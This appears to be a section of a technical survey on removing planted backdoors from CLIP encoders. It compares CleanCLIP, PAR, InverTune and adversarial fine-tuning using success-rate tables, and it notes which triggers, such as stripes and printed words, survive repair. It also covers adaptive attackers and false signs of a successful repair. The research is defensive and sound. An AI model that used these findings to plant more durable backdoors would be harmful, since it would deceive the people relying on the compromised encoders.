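### CleanCLIP and the triggers that survive it

People who download a finished encoder can't clean its training data, but they can fine-tune it on a small set of pairs that they trust. CleanCLIP, the 2023 defence, does this with two losses. The first is CLIP's ordinary loss, which preserves the match between images and captions. The second asks each encoder to recognise altered copies of its own inputs. With $f$ as the image encoder, $g$ as the text encoder, and $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde t_i$ as altered copies of image $x_i$ and caption $t_i$, it is

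$$L_{\text{uni}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x_i),\,f(\tilde x_i))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(f(x_i),\,f(\tilde x_k))}} + \log\frac{e^{\cos(g(t_i),\,g(\tilde t_i))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(g(t_i),\,g(\tilde t_k))}}\right]$$

The first fraction is high when a photo is closer to its own altered copy than to the copies of other photos. The second does the same for captions. Neither fraction compares an image with a caption, so $L_{\text{uni}}$ trains each encoder independently, which should weaken the association between the trigger and the target's name. The total loss is $L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda L_{\text{uni}}$, with $\lambda$ normally set to 1.

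Singh, Croce and Hein argue in *Perturb and Recover* (2024) that this works only against triggers that resemble the alterations. Earlier tests mostly used random noise, either in a small patch or spread faintly over the picture, and the alterations probably include something similar. Singh and colleagues replaced the noise with regular patterns: coloured stripes one pixel wide, low-contrast triangles, and the word "Watermarked" in half-transparent red letters.

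They planted these triggers in OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP by fine-tuning it on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned, with "banana" as the target. They then applied CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs. This lowered the noise patch's success rate from 99.2% to 14.5%, but the rate for a striped patch of the same kind fell only from 99.8% to 62.3%.

Two further experiments by Singh and colleagues support their explanation. When they added stripes to CleanCLIP's list of alterations, the success rate of faint stripes over the whole picture fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, but the success rate of the word "Watermarked" fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%, so a defender would have to guess the trigger in advance. In the other experiment, they raised $\lambda$ as far as 1,000, and the striped patch worked about as well as before. A higher learning rate lowered the patch's success rate to 16.8% but reduced accuracy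 by another three points. They conclude that CleanCLIP removes such triggers only by moving the weights far from their starting values, and that the second loss contributes little.

### Moving away from the poisoned state

Their own method, PAR, makes this movement the explicit aim. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned encoder, $f_P$, and measures how far the embeddings have moved from it:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f(x_i) - f_P(x_i)\rVert^2 = 2 - \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x_i),\,f_P(x_i)\big)$$

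PAR computes the same quantity for the text encoder. While a distance is below a threshold $\tau$, the loss rewards increasing it. Above the threshold, only CLIP's ordinary loss remains, so the encoder recovers its ability to match images with captions. PAR needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target, and it alters images only by adding mild noise and cutting out a small square.

The table compares the two repairs on the ResNet-50. Each cell gives clean accuracy on ImageNet, then the attack success rate.

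| Trigger | Before repair | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 57.5% / 99.2% | 53.0% / 14.5% | 53.3% / 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 57.6% / 99.8% | 53.0% / 62.3% | 53.0% / 42.4% |
| Faint noise | 57.7% / 99.4% | 53.4% / 19.5% | 53.6% / 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 57.6% / 95.6% | 53.1% / 61.8% | 53.5% / 0.1% |
| Triangles | 57.4% / 85.7% | 52.9% / 48.7% | 52.9% / 10.3% |
| "Watermarked" | 56.9% / 95.6% | 53.3% / 42.4% | 53.4% / 18.1% |
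| Slight warping | 57.7% / 99.2% | 52.9% / 0.0% | 54.4% / 0.0% |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 58.6% / 98.8% | 53.8% / 40.1% | 53.4% / 30.4% |

PAR does at least as well in every row and loses about the same amount of accuracy. But the striped patch still works on 42% of images, so it is still a usable backdoor. Raising $\tau$ lowers that percentage further but also reduces accuracy more.

A repair can also appear to work in one test and fail in another. On a ViT-B/32 encoder, PAR lowered the success rate of the triangles on ImageNet from 99.7% to 15.9%. But in a retrieval test, the triangles still brought a caption about the target into the top five results 91.5% of the time. Larger values of $\tau$ hardly changed that rate.

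On the large ViT-L/14, PAR eliminated the striped patch completely, but accuracy fell further, from 73.5% to 65.8%. Cleaning an encoder as a precaution also lowers accuracy. On a ResNet-50 with no planted backdoor, PAR reduced it from 59.6% to 54.3%. Repeated repairs increase the loss. Singh and colleagues cleaned a poisoned model, poisoned it again and cleaned it a second time. Both cleanings removed the trigger, but by the end accuracy had dropped from 58.6% to 48.2%.

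Removing a trigger also requires clean image-caption pairs, and the number of pairs affects the result. With 50,000 pairs instead of 250,000, the striped patch still had a success rate of 76.8%. Computer-generated images with captions can replace real pairs. On the ViT-B/32, 500,000 of them lowered the striped patch's success rate to 3.7%, compared with 50.1% for 250,000 real pairs. But accuracy fell to 48.0%, about 12 points below the poisoned model's.

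Accuracy also doesn't show whether the repaired encoder is still compatible with its old embeddings. Singh and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2.15, which by the formula above corresponds to an average cosine similarity of (2 − 2.15)/2, or about −0.08. A typical image's new embedding is therefore at slightly more than a right angle to its old one. Zero-shot classification still works because the text embeddings move too, but anything built on the old embeddings would stop working. An image search engine would have to embed its whole collection again, and a classifier trained on the old embeddings would need retraining.

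### Reconstructing the trigger first

A more selective approach is to find the backdoor and change only the parts of the encoder that respond to it. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps.

The first step identifies the backdoor's target class by computing an untargeted universal perturbation for the suspect encoder, adding it to 50,000 ImageNet images and checking which class gains the most predictions. A planted backdoor should make one wrong class much easier to reach than any other, so a perturbation optimized to cause any error tends to push images toward that class. In an encoder with Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP backdoor and "mushroom" as the target, the perturbation raised the number of images labelled "mushroom" from 6 to 48,623.

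The signal was weaker for other attacks. With slight warping, "mushroom" gained 26.4 percentage points and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, gained 26.0. With BadEncoder, "mushroom" gained only 4.2 points, though no other class gained more than 0.6.

A clear most common class among an encoder's errors is evidently not proof of a backdoor. Sun and colleagues expect a clean encoder to spread its errors about evenly over the classes, but the perturbation from *X-Transfer Attacks* made OpenAI's own ViT-L/14 label 18.0% of ImageNet pictures "jay". That perturbation was, however, produced by a different procedure from theirs.

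The second step reconstructs a trigger for that target, using the patch formula with a mask and a pattern. Its loss has four parts, which

- pull the altered image towards the target's text and away from other classes,
- keep its embedding from moving further than necessary,
- keep the picture looking similar, and
- keep the mask small.

A reconstructed trigger doesn't have to look like the attacker's as long as it activates the same backdoor. For the six attacks in the study, the reconstructed triggers succeeded on 76% to 91% of images, compared with 80% to 98% for the originals.

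The third step looks for the units that respond to the reconstructed trigger. For each layer, Sun and colleagues compare the average activations with and without it:

$$d = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{triggered}}\rVert}{\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

They select layers where $d$ is more than one standard deviation above its average across all layers. In the ResNet-50 with the BadCLIP backdoor, $d$ was 1.38 in the last of four stages and below 0.18 in the others. They then cluster the neurons in the selected layers into two groups by how much each neuron changes, and retrain only the more affected group.

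The selected layers in the vision transformers were in the first half of the network, whereas He and colleagues found that patches mainly affect heads in the last layer. These findings are compatible because He and colleagues measured what each part adds directly to the embedding, while $d$ also captures earlier layers that pass the signal on.

The retraining makes the selected neurons respond to triggered images as they do to clean ones, while a second loss term keeps the similarity between clean images and their captions at its old value. Without that term, the trigger stopped working, but accuracy fell to 0.12%. Giving it more weight preserves more accuracy but also more of the backdoor. At the highest weight tested, accuracy was 57.0% and the trigger still worked on 10.7% of images.

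The retraining lasts 200 steps and uses a single batch of 64 clean images, while the earlier stages use 50,000 ImageNet images. The whole procedure takes about two hours on one consumer graphics card. The table gives results for the ResNet-50.

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 58.2% | 56.1% | 87.7% | 0.02% |
| Faint noise | 58.7% | 53.5% | 96.4% | 0.14% |
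| Periodic signal | 58.3% | 54.3% | 82.6% | 0.28% |
| Slight warping | 58.6% | 54.8% | 96.2% | 0.09% |
| BadEncoder | 53.1% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 1.02% |
| BadCLIP | 58.3% | 55.3% | 98.4% | 0.49% |

These are the best published figures for repairing CLIP among the methods described here. In the same study, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 17.8% of the time after PAR and 75.2% after CleanCLIP. Plain fine-tuning on clean pairs lowered accuracy by about four points for most attacks, so much of the accuracy lost in the older repairs probably comes from further training on a smaller dataset, not from removing the backdoor.

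The comparison with PAR is less certain than it looks. Sun and colleagues changed PAR's learning rates, starting at a tenth of the original value, because the original settings didn't reproduce its published performance on their larger dataset. For a ViT-B/32 with a BadCLIP backdoor, they report that the attack still succeeded 76.4% of the time after PAR, while Singh and colleagues report 18.2%. The two teams also planted the backdoor differently. The six attacks in the table don't include the striped patch or the word "Watermarked", which were hard for PAR to remove.

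### When the first step goes wrong

InverTune depends on finding the right target. To test this, Sun and colleagues ran its last two steps on the BadCLIP encoder with deliberately wrong targets. When they used "agaric" instead of "mushroom", the repair still worked, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.97%. The rate was still 49.4% with "maillot", the third class on the list, and 78.9% with "bee", which was chosen at random.

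Clean accuracy did not reveal the failure. It was 56.5% after the repair aimed at "bee", slightly higher than after the correct one. A defender who doesn't know the real trigger could therefore believe the encoder was clean.

The search covers the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but CLIP's targets can be any text. Sun and colleagues argue that the classes are varied enough that nearly every target is closely related to one of them, as "mushroom" is to "agaric". This is plausible for everyday objects but less so for targets such as company names or political slogans.

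They also tested attackers who know the method and train the backdoor to resist reconstruction. One such attack lowered the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 63.5%, but the repair still reduced the real trigger's success rate to 0.01%. Both attackers tried to hide the trigger but failed to hide the target. An attacker who made a second class equally easy to reach might disrupt the first step more.

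### Would these repairs work on natural triggers?

All the success rates so far are for planted triggers. Huang and colleagues don't report searching their retrained models for the birthday cake trigger, and the results for CleanCLIP, PAR and InverTune don't show how these methods affect an encoder's natural triggers.

PAR may work less well on natural triggers, because it relies on data without the trigger to restore the encoder's abilities. No ordinary web picture contains a planted checkerboard, but a natural trigger may come from the data that a defender considers clean. Singh and colleagues took their 250,000 clean pairs from Conceptual Captions. If the repeated cake pictures are spread evenly through that dataset, the sample contains roughly 87 of them, and the encoder could relearn the cake while it recovers. It may not, since PAR still brought the faint stripes down to 10.7% when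 50 poisoned images remained in the clean set.

InverTune has a different problem because it relies on one target standing out. Tao and colleagues found natural patches for almost every target they tried in ordinary classifiers. If the same is true of CLIP, repairing the encoder for the most prominent target would leave hundreds of others, and each further repair would reduce accuracy somewhat. Sun and colleagues report that the universal perturbation computed before the repair no longer worked afterwards. But that perturbation had exploited the planted backdoor, so a new one computed for the repaired encoder might still work.

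### Adversarial fine-tuning

A defence against natural triggers in general has to make the encoder less sensitive to small changes of any kind. Adversarial fine-tuning does this by computing a harmful perturbation for each training image and teaching the encoder to ignore it. Two versions exist for CLIP's image encoder. TeCoA, by Mao and others (2023), uses ImageNet labels and trains the encoder to keep each perturbed picture close to the name of its class. FARE, by Schlarmann and others (2024), needs no labels. With $f_0$ as the original encoder, it looks for

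$$\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\,\lVert f(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\rVert^2$$

The inner part finds the perturbation $\delta$ that moves the embedding furthest from its original position without changing any colour value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer part changes the encoder so that even this perturbation leaves the embedding close to that position. Because the new encoder is trained to match the original embeddings, models built on the old encoder are more likely to work with it than with one modified by PAR.

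In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang and colleagues tested their universal perturbations on both. The encoders had been trained with $\epsilon = 2/255$. The table gives the average relative loss of zero-shot accuracy over eight datasets, with the nine ordinary encoders for comparison.

| Type of perturbation | Ordinary encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each colour value changed by at most 12 steps | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
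| Penalty on total size, no limit per pixel | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Visible patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

The training protects well against faint perturbations, even when the attack can make changes six times as large as those used in training. It protects less well when the attacker can concentrate the change in some pixels, and it offers no protection against patches. Huang and colleagues explain that the encoders had learned to resist only one type of change, and note that training CLIP against several types at once has not been explored.

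Huang and colleagues computed their perturbations on ordinary encoders, and a perturbation computed directly on FARE or TeCoA would probably do more damage. The attacks were also untargeted, so the figures don't measure how often one pattern could force an answer the attacker chose.

Huang and colleagues point out that the training also usually lowers accuracy on clean images and takes too much computation for web-scale datasets. A relative loss doesn't show the drop in clean accuracy, because it is measured from the accuracy that remains after hardening. In Tao and colleagues' experiments on ordinary classifiers, the level of hardening that defeated small patches lowered clean accuracy by nearly 20 points.

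### Making CLIP read less

A sticky note with a word on it changes many pixels by large amounts. FARE and TeCoA don't train against such changes, and the results for patches suggest these methods probably wouldn't help. *Dyslexify* (2025) and the 2026 method by Liu, Ye and colleagues instead suppress the components inside the encoder that carry written words to the embedding, without retraining the model.

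Liu, Ye and colleagues report a loss of at most 1% on ordinary images, but this understates the damage, because most photographs in standard test sets can be classified without reading anything. Other tasks depend on reading. Two medicine boxes may differ only in the name printed on them, a shop sign may be the only clue to what the shop sells, and a content filter that can't read will miss an insult written across a harmless picture. CLIP needs its response to written words for these tasks, so suppressing that response would damage the encoder.

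A defender doesn't need to preserve an encoder's response to a planted checkerboard, because nobody uses it. But the attention heads that let the written word "iPod" override an apple also help the encoder recognise an iPod box. A fair test of a defence against written triggers would therefore report how well the encoder still recognises text, as well as its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Because these methods act while the model is running, a developer could turn suppression on for some tasks and off for others. A system that sorts photographs of fruit doesn't need to read text in the image, but one that answers questions about street scenes does. The developer could instead choose an encoder that is less affected by written words, but this is less convenient and did not clearly help in Westerhoff and colleagues' preliminary test with LLaVA.
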